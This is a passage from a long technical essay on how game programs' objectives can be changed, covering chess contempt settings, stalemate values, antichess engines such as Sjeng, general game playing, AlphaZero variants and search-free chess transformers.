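The failure is also weaker evidence about the original engine's abilities than it seems. By Muller's argument, most of a chess program's knowledge about winning material would still be useful for losing, but the minus sign makes the program apply it against the new goal. A programmer who kept that knowledge and revised the endgame terms might get a far more capable losing program from the same engine. This would take more work than adding Garfinkel's minus sign, but much less than writing a new evaluation function from scratch.

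A match between two copies of an engine, both trying to lose, could settle part of this. One copy would have every sign reversed, and the other would have reversed payoffs and an evaluation revised along the lines Blass described. If Blass is right, the revised copy should lose most of the games. Two revised copies might still draw nearly all of their games, because both would try to win material in the opening and possibly neither would get far enough ahead to force the other to give checkmate.

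## What happens when the rules or payoffs change

Programmers have also given chess engines objectives less drastic than trying to lose. Some changed the value of a single result, such as a draw, which left almost the whole program in place. Others adapted an engine to a chess variant with different rules and a reversed winning condition, which required new piece values and a different search near the leaves of the search tree.

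### The value of a draw

Most programs score a draw as 0, halfway between a loss and a win. But a program that is much stronger than its opponent can expect more than half a point if it plays on, even from a level position. Many engines therefore have a *contempt* setting. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor*, this setting scores draws lower against weaker opponents and higher against stronger ones.

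Costalba (2012), in *Add experimental contempt factor*, gave Stockfish a penalty for draws, in a version he called very crude. The search returned a negative score instead of zero whenever a line ended in a draw by repetition or by the fifty-move rule. Suppose the program can either repeat moves or play on in a position that it scores at −0.10, a tenth of a pawn behind. If a draw scores zero, the program takes it. With a contempt of 20 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), the draw scores −0.20, so the program plays on. Minimax gives the opponent the opposite value, so the search treats the draw as worth +0.20 to the opponent.

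Stockfish's developers later raised the program's estimates instead of lowering the draw score. Adding 0.20 to the estimate for every unfinished position turns −0.10 into +0.10 and leaves the draw at 0, so the program again plays on. People who used Stockfish for analysis disliked the inflated scores. In the forum thread *New Stockfish contempt*, a user called Jouni complained that Stockfish rated Black 0.11 ahead after White's most common first move.

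Contempt helped against weaker opponents. In *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326* (Nicolet, 2018), the Stockfish developer Stéphane Nicolet reports tests against Stockfish 7, which was about 130 Elo points weaker than the then-current version. The gain rose with the contempt setting, from zero at 0 centipawns to 30 Elo points at 40 centipawns. By the Elo formula, a 30-point gain raises the stronger program's expected score from about 68 to 71.5 percent.

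Against equal opponents, the developers looked for the highest setting that did no harm. Settings of 10, 15 and 20 centipawns passed a test designed to catch losses of about three Elo points, and 25 failed, so they made 20 the default. At a very long time control, that setting scored 2.3 points better than no contempt over 8,521 games, with a margin of error of 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. In a thread started by Quisinsky, in *FCT1*, the programmer lucasart had predicted that a setting of 10 would make no measurable difference against equal engines and would gain perhaps five points on a rating list that included weaker ones.

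Nicolet (2021) removed Stockfish's contempt option, which had the same effect as setting it to 0 (*Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*). In *Stockfish no longer has contempt*, Birchfield (2021) wrote that she had never understood why Stockfish had the option, since it made the evaluation less accurate. Another forum member answered that it was meant to collect points against weaker opponents.

Contempt, which lowers the score a program gives to draws, can be a new objective or a better prediction under the old one. A program rated 130 points above its opponent can expect about 0.68 points from a level position, compared with 0.5 for a draw, so lowering the draw score helps it maximise its tournament points. If a tournament awarded nothing for draws, a programmer might make the same edit because the payoffs had changed. The program would play the same moves in both cases, and only the programmer would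 know the reason for the edit.

A badly chosen draw value can make a program give up an advantage. The wiki describes a game from the 1990 world microcomputer championship in which the program Échec drew by repetition against Mephisto from an almost winning position, apparently because it valued the draw at about four pawns.

### The value of stalemate

Stalemate is rarer than other draws, so changing its value should affect fewer games. In *Request for engines with modified stalemate values*, Steamhammer asked for engines that award three quarters of a point for stalemating the opponent and a quarter for being stalemated, based on a proposal by the former world champion Emanuel Lasker. Álvaro Begué replied that the change should be trivial. In his own engine, it would mean replacing one zero in the search function with a number such as −200 centipawns.

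Muller, who had argued that a losing program needs material, predicted that the new value would make very little difference to chess, and guessed that it might lower the proportion of draws by two percentage points. Players usually need about the same advantage to force stalemate as to force checkmate, so the stronger side would normally prefer checkmate. The main exceptions are endings with a king and pawn against a king. Steamhammer expected a drop of more than five percentage points. Neither tested these estimates.

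Muller also thought Begué's edit was not enough, because an engine usually commits to an ending long before its search reaches a stalemate. If the program scores a stalemate in its favour at +5, it might force one immediately in a winning position that it scores at only +3 because the checkmate lies beyond its search. If it scores stalemate at +0.5, it will keep a one-pawn lead, scored at +1, until its search shows that every other line ends in a draw. By then it may be too late to force the stalemate. Muller's solution was to add rules to the evaluation function for identifying endings likely to lead to stalemate.

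The engine Deuterium already had separate settings for stalemate and three other kinds of draw. Its programmer, who posts as Ferdy, set the stalemate score to −500 centipawns for the side with no legal move and tried it on Steamhammer's test positions. In one position, Black has to trade knights and then sacrifice a pawn and a bishop to leave the white king without a move. Deuterium chose a knight retreat until its search reached depth 15, when it found the whole line. So the changed payoff works with the old evaluation when the search can reach the stalemate. The positions don't test whether the engine would choose the right ending earlier in the game, which was Muller's concern.

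### Playing style

A programmer can also change a program's style of play without changing the payoffs. The Chessprogramming wiki publishes a patch that makes CPW-Engine, a program intended for teaching, attack more. The modified evaluation function counts how many pieces attack squares near the enemy king and how often they do so. The wiki describes the patched engine as about as strong as the original but much more entertaining to watch.

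It gives no match results, so "roughly" could mean a difference of many Elo points. Stockfish's contempt tests better measure how much strength a change in style loses. In NCM's *Dev Builds » 20171205-0625* (2017), the developers warned that any setting other than zero would change the style of play a lot, but they measured no loss of strength against equal opponents at 20 centipawns. Vizvezdenec (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20181119-0847*, raised the default to 24 for reasons that included more interesting middlegames and a higher place on the rating lists.

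By Dennett's standard, the patched CPW-Engine has acquired a goal, because an opponent can predict its moves better by assuming that it wants to attack the king. But it will still choose another move if its search shows that the attack would lose the game.

### Antichess

Antichess, also called losing chess or suicide chess, changes both the payoffs and the rules. A player who can capture must do so. The king is an ordinary piece that the opponent can capture, and a pawn can promote to a king. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Losing Chess*, there is no castling, check or checkmate. Under the international rules, a player wins by losing every piece or by having no legal move. On FICS, an internet chess server, if a player has no legal move, the side with fewer pieces wins.

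Forcing an opponent to win pieces is much easier in antichess, because captures are compulsory and a player can put a piece where the opponent has to take it. In ordinary chess, Blass had to take most of his opponent's pieces before he could force the opponent to checkmate him.

Suppose White has a knight on b1 and a pawn on h2, and Black has only a rook on a8. If it is White's turn, White moves the knight to a3. Black's only legal move is to take it. White then pushes the pawn to h3, and the rook has to take that too. White has no pieces left and wins. If it is Black's turn instead, Black moves the rook to a3, the knight has to take it, and Black wins.

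The material is the same in both cases, so a formula that only rewards or only penalises having pieces gives them the same score. A four-ply search solves both. It also takes little computation, because when captures are compulsory, a player who can capture often has only one legal move.

Having few pieces can even be a disadvantage in antichess, since a player needs pieces to offer and safe moves to make while waiting. *The Antichess Degenerate Curve*, a Lichess article by a strong player, explains that a player with few pieces left usually loses if they cannot sacrifice them. One pawn often loses to a large group of pieces. The article adds that grandmasters avoid giving up pieces so that they have more legal moves. Mobility is therefore useful in antichess as in ordinary chess, although for a different purpose.

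An analysis of antichess games played on Lichess in October 2021 compared Stockfish's evaluation of each position with the eventual result. The side with the better evaluation scored worse, except where Stockfish had found a forced win, whereas in other variants it usually scored better. Players with more legal moves also tended to lose. The negative relation between evaluation and result disappeared only at a rating of about 1800, which is higher than 93 percent of players. The side with the better evaluation probably scored worse because most players cannot convert these advantages, though one expert also warned that Stockfish gives scores of about +7 to some drawn positions.

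Games between average antichess players are poor training data. If a programmer fitted evaluation weights to the results of these games, as Buro fitted his to the results of Othello positions, some of the weights might get the wrong sign.

### One search for several games

Sjeng, an open-source engine, uses largely the same search code to play ordinary chess and several variants, including suicide chess and losers chess. Captures are compulsory in both of these variants, but in losers chess the king keeps its special role, and a player wins by losing everything except the king or by being checkmated.

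All the variants use the same alpha-beta function, hash table for positions already searched, and records of moves that caused cutoffs. The main change to the end of the game is a small one, to the score for having no legal move. In ordinary chess, it scores as a loss if the king is in check and as a draw otherwise, while in suicide and losers chess it scores as a win.

The evaluation functions are separate. The one for losers chess, in Sjeng's *leval.c*, has its own table for central squares and its own mobility terms. Sjeng also has different piece values for each game:

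| Piece | Ordinary chess | Losers chess | Suicide chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 100 | 80 | 15 |
| Knight | 310 | 320 | 150 |
| Bishop | 325 | 270 | 0 |
| Rook | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| Queen | 900 | 400 | 50 |
| King | 4000 | 1000 | 500 |

None of these values is negative, even in games where the program has to lose its pieces. This fits Muller's argument that playing for the opposite result does not mean negating the evaluation. No simple rule converts the first column into the third, since a queen goes from nearly twice the value of a rook to a third of it. One possible reason is that the opponent can use compulsory captures to force a long-range piece around the board, whereas a king can capture only adjacent pieces.

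Some shortcuts in the search also depend on the rules of ordinary chess. In suicide chess, Sjeng turns off three of them:

- *Null-move pruning* often fails because passing would be better than the only legal move, like the rook's capture on a3.
- *Futility pruning* skips moves near the leaves if the side to move is too far behind in material to catch up. In suicide chess, being behind in material may not be bad.
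- *Quiescence search* lets a player stop capturing when further captures would be harmful. In suicide chess, a player has no such choice.

In their place, Sjeng searches one ply deeper whenever a player has only one legal move. This helps it follow forced sequences to the end.

Before its alpha-beta search in suicide chess, Sjeng normally spends up to a third of its time looking for a forced win with *proof-number search*. This method gives each position two numbers. The proof number estimates how many more positions the program must show to be won in order to prove a win, and the disproof number is the equivalent for ruling one out. If it is the program's turn, one winning move is enough, so the proof number is the lowest among the moves. If it is the opponent's turn, every reply must lose, so it is the sum:

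program to move: proof = min(proof₁, …, proofₙ), disproof = disproof₁ + … + disproofₙ

opponent to move: proof = proof₁ + … + proofₙ, disproof = min(disproof₁, …, disproofₙ)

A proven win has a proof number of 0. For an undecided position with n legal moves, Sjeng starts with a proof number of 1 and a disproof number of n if Sjeng is to move, and the reverse if the opponent is to move, with a small correction in very long lines. Suppose one move leaves the opponent one reply and another leaves 20. The resulting positions have proof numbers of 1 and 20, so the program explores the first move further, without using piece values. This preference for restricting the opponent comes from counting legal moves, as it did in Beal and Smith's experiment with random numbers.

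Sjeng's developers arrived at this combination over several versions. The version history lists a suicide mode without alpha-beta in version 8.0 and another new mode in version 11, whose code uses both methods. The developers also added opening books and endgame databases specifically for suicide chess, since established openings in ordinary chess are no guide to that game.

*Fairy-Stockfish* and *Multi-Variant Stockfish* likewise adapt one alpha-beta engine, Stockfish, to many chess variants. *Antichess*, a Lichess post by a player who used both to analyse that variant, reports that Multi-Variant Stockfish was far better at finding forced wins in the opening, probably because it prunes more aggressively. But Fairy-Stockfish was better when a player had to improve a position slowly, and Multi-Variant Stockfish sometimes overestimated lines that turned out to be drawn.

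### Watkins's proof

Mark Watkins, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, used proof-number search to show that White can always win antichess by starting with 1.e3, which moves the king's pawn one square. Watkins's *Losing Chess* describes the proof, which he finished in 2016. The proof contains a winning line against each of Black's 20 possible replies. It holds under both the international and the FICS rules, according to the University of Sydney's *Losing Chess* page.

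The proof contains about 863 million positions. It gives one move for White whenever it is White's turn, and every legal reply for Black. Each line stops only when the result is certain. About 31 percent of the lines end with White having no pieces, and 29 percent end with White having pieces but no legal move. The other 40 percent reach a position with at most four pieces, which Watkins looked up in a table of exact results. Black has only one legal move in about 87 percent of the positions where it is Black's turn, which helps explain how such a long proof was possible.

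To find these lines, Watkins used a two-level version of proof-number search (PN²). At each leaf of the main tree, the program runs a second proof-number search and uses the results to choose where to search next. These results replace the estimate that a chess program would get from an evaluation function. For the harder replies, Watkins also relied on other rules of thumb and human judgement, which were sometimes wrong. In one line, he spent 14 months on a move that did not work, then tried a different move and completed the proof for that line in a few hours on 128 processor cores.

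Watkins estimates that he used 200 to 300 years of computing time on a single core and searched about 10^16 positions, about 100 times as many as Schaeffer's team needed to solve checkers. In 2019, Anatoli Shmarlouski found that the endgame tables in the first version of the proof wrongly listed a position as won, because of a bug involving *en passant*, a special pawn capture. Watkins corrected the tables and published a revised proof.

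A program that follows Watkins's antichess proof plays White perfectly after 1.e3, which supports Bostrom's claim that a system can be highly capable at an unusual goal. Watkins designed his search for antichess and left out the evaluation function, so the result isn't evidence that a chess engine is easy to convert.

The later project in the *Antichess* post used an evaluation function again. Its author wanted to know how quickly White can win, but found that proof-number search handles positions badly when White has a clear advantage but no forced win yet. In one ending, Watkins's solution took 163 moves when 29 were enough. The author and several strong players used Fairy-Stockfish to choose moves, with human corrections, and found wins in fewer than 80 moves against every reply. Against 1...e6, the longest line fell from 197 moves to 72. For the five hardest replies, they stopped at positions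 where the engine reported a forced win instead of writing out every line.

### What carried over

| Part of the program | New value for a draw or stalemate | From ordinary chess to suicide chess |
|---|---|---|
| Move generation | Kept | Kept, with compulsory captures and new rules for kings |
| Alpha-beta | Kept | Kept in Sjeng, with proof-number search added |
| Hash table and records of cutoffs | Kept | Code kept, but not the stored scores |
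| Scores of finished games | One value changed | Replaced |
| Piece values | Kept | Replaced |
| Null move, futility pruning and quiescence search | Kept | Turned off in Sjeng |
| Endgame knowledge | Needs new rules for stalemate | Replaced |
| Opening book | Kept | Replaced |

Trying captures first causes less trouble in antichess than it would for a program trying to lose at ordinary chess. Antichess players must capture when they can, so when captures are available, the program only has to decide which one to try first.

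The table shows which parts the developers reused, but not how much skill carried over. Contempt is the only change here whose effect on strength anyone measured in large matches. Sjeng's website estimates the program's rating in ordinary chess at about 2450, but for suicide and losers chess it reports only that the program beats "all but the very best humans". Even an antichess rating would not show how much skill carried over, because Elo ratings compare players of the same game. Beating most people may also be easier in antichess, where a player rated 1800 on Lichess ranks above 93 percent of the others.

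## Programs that are given only the rules

In Sjeng, changing the score for having no legal move took one small edit, but suicide chess also needed new piece values, which people had to supply. If a program could derive such values from the rules and payoffs by itself, changing its objective would be much easier. Programs can do this to some extent. Some analyse the rules before the first move, some play random games to the end, and some train a new evaluation on billions of practice positions.

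### Who analyses the game

Barney Pell, a researcher at Cambridge, thought that a program's victories were weak evidence of its intelligence, because its programmer had usually done the interesting part of the work. To illustrate this, Pell (1992) imagined in *METAGAME* a researcher who will soon receive the rules of a game and have a fixed time to write a program that plays it against experts for money. He asked what advice specialists in computer games could give this researcher.

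If the game turns out to be chess, the researcher should use the latest version of Deep Thought. For a game without a champion program, the specialists could recommend alpha-beta and fast code for updating the board. But the search also needs an evaluation function, and Pell found that specialists had very little explicit advice on which features to include. They knew more about setting the weights, and were beginning to see that some features, such as mobility, matter in many games.

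Machine learning had not solved the problem either. Most learning programs improved by watching or playing experts, which doesn't explain how the experts became good. Pell's example was the *passed pawn*, a pawn that no enemy pawn can block or capture as it advances. A program could learn the value of such a pawn by seeing one promote and win a game. But promotion takes many careful moves, so it rarely happens unless a player is trying for it. Two beginners who learn only from each other may never see it.

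Pell proposed a new kind of contest, in which a public program would generate games from a large class. The competing programs would receive the rules only after their programmers could no longer help. If a program then won at many different games, its programmer could not have analysed each of them in advance.

### Piece values from the rules

Pell wrote a program called Metagamer for this contest. It plays what he called symmetric chess-like games, a class that includes chess, checkers and shogi. The program reads a game's rules, builds an evaluation function from them and uses it in a general search routine.

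Pell (1993), in *deriving piece values from mobility*, posted the values it calculated for chess pieces. Each is the sum of four numbers. Two are the maximum and the average number of squares that the piece can reach in one move on an empty board. The other two are the maximum and average of its *eventual mobility*, which also counts squares that are several moves away, but gives them less weight. Pell's figures match the formula

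E = Σ 1/2^m(s)

where the sum covers every square s that the piece can ever reach, and m(s) is the number of moves it needs. A rook's own square counts as 1. It can reach 14 squares in one move and the other 49 in two, so E = 1 + 14/2 + 49/4 = 20.25. These counts are the same wherever the rook stands, so its total value is 14 + 14 + 20.25 + 20.25 = 68.5.

The mathematician Noam Elkies pointed out in the same thread that raw mobility overstates a bishop's value, because a bishop can never leave the squares of one colour. Eventual mobility allows for this. A bishop would be worth 64 percent more than a knight by the one-move counts alone (21.75 against 13.25), but is worth only 12 percent more when all four numbers are used.

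| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metagamer | 5.6 | 39.9 | 44.7 | 68.5 | 95.7 |
| Metagamer, scaled to knight = 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Usual values | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

The values for the knight, bishop and rook are good, even though the program had not played a single game. The queen's value is too low, and the pawn's is so low that a knight is worth seven pawns. The mobility terms count only the pawn's forward step and give no credit for promotion. Metagamer also had terms for other properties, but Pell had switched them off for this listing.

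*Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (Pell, 1993) reports that the derived values followed much the same pattern as those experts use. They were good enough for "competitive performance" the first time the program played a game, and the program's knowledge also proved useful in games that Pell had not known in advance. In chess and checkers, the program arrived at some familiar strategies that programmers write into specialised programs by hand. However, "competitive" is a loose term that could cover a large difference in strength.

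Mobility on an empty board is also a limited source of knowledge. Metagamer could not calculate it for pieces that move by hopping over others. After Pell announced his thesis, *Strategy Generation and Evaluation for Meta-Game Playing* (1993), in a newsgroup, a reader asked how the program would handle pieces whose value changes during the game. Pell agreed that fixed values could be improved on and said they were only one part of the evaluation.

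A more serious problem for changing the objective is that the four mobility terms do not depend on it. *METAGAME Game-Playing Workbench 2.0.0* lists losing versions of chess and checkers among the games Pell had translated for the program. If the pieces move the same way in losing chess as in ordinary chess, they get the same mobility values. Yet Sjeng's piece values for suicide chess are very different from its values for ordinary chess. Metagamer could produce such a difference only through its other terms, some of which do refer to the goal. Pell had also chosen the list of possible terms himself, so the program still depended on human analysis, though of the whole class of games rather than of each game.

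### Evaluations derived from the payoffs

*General game playing* extends this idea to a much wider range of games. The programs receive a formal description of a game, including its payoffs, and must then play without human help. *Regular Boardgames* (2017) traces general game playing to work by Pitrat in 1968, and dates its modern era to 2005, when a Stanford group announced an annual competition. The wider range matters even for familiar games, because Pell's language could not express the complete rules of chess. In the version of chess he posted with his piece values, pawns never move two squares and a player wins by stalemating the opponent.

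The first successful programs in these competitions, including ClunePlayer, the 2005 champion, used minimax search with an automatically derived evaluation function. *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing* (Clune, 2011) describes how to replace the full game with a simpler model of its mobility, payoffs and termination. The program measures each of these using features it finds in the game's description, and it prefers stable features, whose values change little from one position to the next.

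Fluxplayer, by Stephan Schiffel and Michael Thielscher, won the following year. According to *Fluxplayer* (2007), it built its evaluation function with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. This lets a program measure how close a position is to meeting the conditions for a win. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player needs three marks in a line. The program might count a mark in place as 0.9 and a missing one as 0.1 (illustrative values) and multiply the three numbers. A line with one mark would then score 0.009, a line with two 0.081 and a complete line 0.729. If the rules said that a complete line loses, the program would apply the same measure to the opponent's lines. A new objective therefore produces a new evaluation function without any work by the programmer.

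But a position can be close to satisfying the conditions for a win without being close to winning. In Othello, a measure based only on the winning condition would reward having more discs now, the strategy that Rosenbloom called a miserable failure. Clune's model accounts for mobility separately, which should help in Othello, but it does so only because a person had already decided that mobility is important in games generally.

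### Playing the game out

CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavík University, chose its moves by Monte Carlo simulation instead of using an evaluation function of this kind (Björnsson and Finnsson, *CADIAPLAYER*, 2009). To score a position, the program plays many games from there to the end and averages their payoffs. Each simulated game is called a *playout*. In the simplest version, both sides move at random. The average still depends on the payoffs, unlike the random numbers that Beal and Smith put at the leaves.

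Nim gives a small example, again with piles of 1, 1 and 3 matches and the program to move. Taking the last match wins in normal play and loses in misère play. The table gives the exact averages that random playouts would approach, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1.

| Program's move | Piles left | Program takes the last match | Normal play | Misère play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the whole pile of 3 | 1, 1 | 100% | +1 | −1 |
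| Reduces the 3 to 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0% | −1 | +1 |
| Reduces the 3 to 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Takes a pile of 1 | 1, 3 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The program picks the first move in normal play and the second in misère play, as a perfect player would. To switch between the two games, a programmer only has to exchange the two payoffs.

However, reversing the payoffs in random playouts has the same effect as negating the estimates. The simulated players choose their moves at random, so they play the same games whatever the payoffs are. If a move averages +0.3, it will average −0.3 after the reversal. A program that used only these averages would therefore rank the moves in the opposite order, even if the same move was best in both games.

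Suppose the piles contain 2 and 3 matches. The only winning move in either version is to reduce the 3 to 2. But random playouts give all five possible moves an average of 0 in both versions. They give 0 to every Nim position that still has a pile of more than one match, so they don't help until late in the game.

The program can find the winning move by combining playouts with search. If it leaves 2 and 2, the opponent must leave either 1 and 2 or a single pile of 2. In each case the program has a reply that averages +1. In normal play it leaves 1 and 1 or takes both matches, and in misère play it leaves a single match. After any other first move, the opponent has such a reply. So a three-ply search with playouts at the leaves plays correctly in both games, making the same first move in each and diverging only later.

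This is the difference between reversing an evaluation and reversing an objective. The playouts provide estimates for the new payoffs, and the search finds how both players' choices change. CadiaPlayer did both with Monte Carlo tree search, which favors moves that have done well for the side to move.

The method worked well in competition. *CadiaPlayer Strikes Again* (2008) reports that CadiaPlayer beat ClunePlayer in the final of the 2008 championship, as it had in 2007. Two finals don't show that playouts are generally better than derived evaluations, but Finnsson and Björnsson later described Monte Carlo tree search as mainstream among general game players.

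They also wrote that chess-like games had been quite challenging for such programs. One likely reason is that random players seldom find a checkmate, even when they are far ahead, so the result of a playout is a poor guide to who stands better. Finnsson and Björnsson, in *Simulation Control in General Game Playing Agents*, argue that competitive play requires guiding the playouts towards more sensible moves. The program then has to learn during play which moves are sensible, so it again needs some game-specific knowledge.

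### What the generality costs

Playouts take a lot of computing time. If one move wins 52 percent of its playouts in the long run and another wins 50 percent, the standard error of the difference between them after n playouts each is about 0.5 × √(2/n). The program needs about 5,000 playouts per move to reduce this error to one percentage point, half the true difference. A hand-written formula scores a position at once, but the score may be wrong, and repeating the calculation will not correct it.

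A general player has other disadvantages. Fluxplayer has to use logical reasoning to work out which moves are legal, whereas a chess engine has code written for the purpose. Fluxplayer also has no opening book and little time to prepare.

The competitions don't show how much strength a program loses this way, because general players meet only each other. Pell had warned that a program with a more general analysis might not play well against highly specialised machines. Perhaps the most relevant figure is the 760 or so Elo points that Telepath, a specialised chess engine, lost when its positional knowledge was removed. A general player can derive some positional knowledge from the rules, so it might lose less than Telepath for lack of it, but it would probably search much more slowly than a chess engine.

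### Learning the evaluation again

A program with more time can learn a new evaluation function from its own games. DeepMind's AlphaZero does this with a neural network. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and a value v between −1 and +1. The probabilities guide a Monte Carlo tree search, and v replaces the playout. The program plays against itself, and training reduces (z − v)², where z is the result of the game. If the payoffs change, z changes, and the network learns to predict the new results.

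In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch, with the same settings each time, for ordinary chess and for nine variants with small rule changes. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, assessed the games.

Each network trained for a million steps of 4,096 positions, or about 4.1 billion positions. The program used about 12 percent as many training samples as it generated positions, so it must have generated roughly 34 billion. With 800 simulations for each move, that is about 27 trillion simulations per variant. Metagamer, by comparison, needed no games to set its piece values. But this much training is not unusual for a modern engine, since Stockfish's developers now use hundreds of billions of positions for ordinary chess alone.

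The results answer Pell's objection about two beginners who never discover the passed pawn. In *torpedo chess*, pawns can move two squares at a time from anywhere on the board. Kramnik found that passed pawns are very important in this variant because they are hard to stop. AlphaZero had learned this without human games, and in 28.7 percent of its games a pawn promoted with one of the new double steps. During training, the program added noise to its move probabilities and chose the first 30 plies of each game partly at random, which probably helped it discover such plans.

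Tomašev and colleagues also estimated what each piece is worth, by fitting a simple formula to the results of 10,000 fast games per variant. They set the pawn to 1, but the changes are easier to see if we set the knight to 3 instead:

| Game | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 1.0 | 3 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 1.0 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 9.1 |
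| Torpedo chess | 1.3 | 3 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.7 | 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 9.9 |

Most of the change is in the value of the pawn, the only piece with new moves in the last two games. Metagamer's method would correctly raise the pawn's value, because a pawn that can step sideways has up to three moves on an empty board instead of one. Self-play also gives sensible values for ordinary pawns and queens, which Metagamer's mobility terms did not.

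Counting stalemate as a win changes only a payoff, and its effect was small. With one minute per move, White scored 51.1 percent, compared with 50.8 percent in ordinary chess. Kramnik thought that the change made little difference before the endgame and that the defender could almost always manage without stalemate. This agrees with Muller's prediction. The openings hardly changed either. On average, the network trained on this variant assigns an opening from ordinary chess a probability about 13 times lower than the ordinary network does. For the network trained with sideways pawn moves, the probability is about 30 billion times lower.

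AlphaZero followed its payoffs very literally. In another of the variants, players can capture their own pieces, and the program occasionally captured its own queen when it was already winning. It also often chose stalemate over checkmate when both counted as wins. A win was worth +1 however long it took, so training did not favor faster wins. Samuel's checkers program had needed a small discount on its scores to finish won games, but Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero without one. A program with a hand-crafted evaluation would normally avoid giving up a queen for nothing, because its formula counts the queen's value even when the queen is no longer needed.

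This is good evidence that a program can rebuild its knowledge when the rules or payoffs change, but not that it always becomes equally strong. Tomašev and colleagues had no other strong programs to compare with theirs in these variants. They assumed that the ten networks were about equally good because the changes were mostly minor, and Kramnik's judgement of the games suggests that the level of play was high. None of the variants made losing the objective.

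Training from scratch may not always be necessary. Fairy-Stockfish keeps its alpha-beta search and can load a separate network for each variant. Reusing part of an old network could reduce the training further, depending on how much the game has changed. The opening choices of a network trained for ordinary chess are still mostly reasonable when stalemate becomes a win, but they are much less useful when pawns can move only one square at a time. The network trained with that pawn rule assigns 60 percent of the probability for White's first move to four short pawn moves, to which the ordinary chess network assigns only 13 percent in total.

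## Whether the lesson carries over to learned systems

Tomašev and colleagues had to retrain AlphaZero when they changed a payoff, but its search and payoffs were still ordinary code outside the network. Some newer networks play strong chess without a search program. In these networks, one training run produces the judgement of positions, any looking ahead and whatever serves as the aim, all in the same millions of parameters, so a programmer who wants a different objective has no line of code to change.

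### Strong chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained such a network on Stockfish's judgements. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and let Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This gave 15.3 billion examples of a position, a move and Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after it. They converted Stockfish's score of c centipawns to a percentage with the formula

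win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c))

so a lead of one pawn counts as about 59 percent. The largest network, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 270 million adjustable numbers, learned to predict these percentages. To choose a move, the program asks the network about each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. It never generates the opponent's replies.

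The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In their own tournament, the network finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied its labels. With that gap, it should score about 9 percent against that version.

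The network doesn't search during a game, but it learned to approximate the results of billions of searches that Stockfish had already run. Stockfish's own evaluation network also approximates search results, on a smaller scale. The experiment therefore shows how much of what search finds can be stored in a network, but it doesn't show that search was unnecessary.

The 2895 rating is also out of date. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the team behind the engine Leela Chess Zero, described networks of similar size that played better with less computation. One of these networks, without search, found the only drawing move in a fortress and scored the position as a draw, whereas Deep Blue needed special circuits to recognise fortresses.

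### Why there is no payoff to edit

Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on Stockfish's labels, which already reflected the payoffs for chess. During a game, the program runs the network and compares its outputs. It never looks up the value of a win, so there is no such value to change from +1 to −1.

Making the program play the move with the lowest prediction instead would repeat Worstfish's fault, because each prediction is based on the program playing to win afterwards. Changing the objective properly would require new labels, and producing them would first require an engine that plays for the new objective as well as Stockfish plays for the old one. The original labels took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish running without parallel computation.

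Even a small change to the value of a draw is difficult. A prediction of 50 percent can mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing, and the network does not distinguish them. Leela's network does, because it also gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. A programmer can combine these with any payoffs u:

v = u(win) × P(win) + u(draw) × P(draw) + u(loss) × P(loss)

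Suppose the probabilities of a win, draw and loss are 40, 20 and 40 percent in one position, and 10, 80 and 10 percent in another. With the usual payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, both positions are worth 0. If a draw counts as −0.2, they are worth −0.04 and −0.16, so the program chooses the first, sharper position. This payoff can be changed at play time, but not every payoff can. The probabilities describe games in which both sides tried to win, so exchanging the payoffs for winning and losing would only negate the old evaluation.

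Ruoss and colleagues added two rules by hand. One of them is for draws by repetition. Their network receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The program checks for this and sets the move's value to 50 percent. Someone who wanted to avoid draws could lower that number, although the rule works only one move ahead.

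The other rule helped the program finish won games. Every forced checkmate had the label 100 percent, however long it took, so the program sometimes switched between different winning plans and failed to win. When its top five moves all scored above 99 percent and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest. Samuel had solved the same problem by applying a discount in the search tree, which this network does not have.

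A trained network can have a setting that works at play time if its training included one. Maia-3, a network that imitates human players, takes a rating as one of its inputs. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, varied this input from 700 to 2500 without changing any of the network's weights. The rating k enters as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers:

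e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

For a rating of 1000, the mixture is 80 percent weak and 20 percent strong. As Litman raised the rating, the parts of the network that most influenced a fork moved deeper, by 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer in an eight-layer network. So one input can reorganise much of the computation. The rating controls how well the network plays, not what it plays for. But a developer could presumably train a payoff input the same way, using games played for many different payoffs.

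### Look-ahead inside Leela

A network that runs no search program might still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using the part of Leela that proposes moves, with its usual external search switched off. Leela's network keeps a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares. Fifteen layers update these lists in turn, and components called *attention heads* copy information from one square's list to another's.

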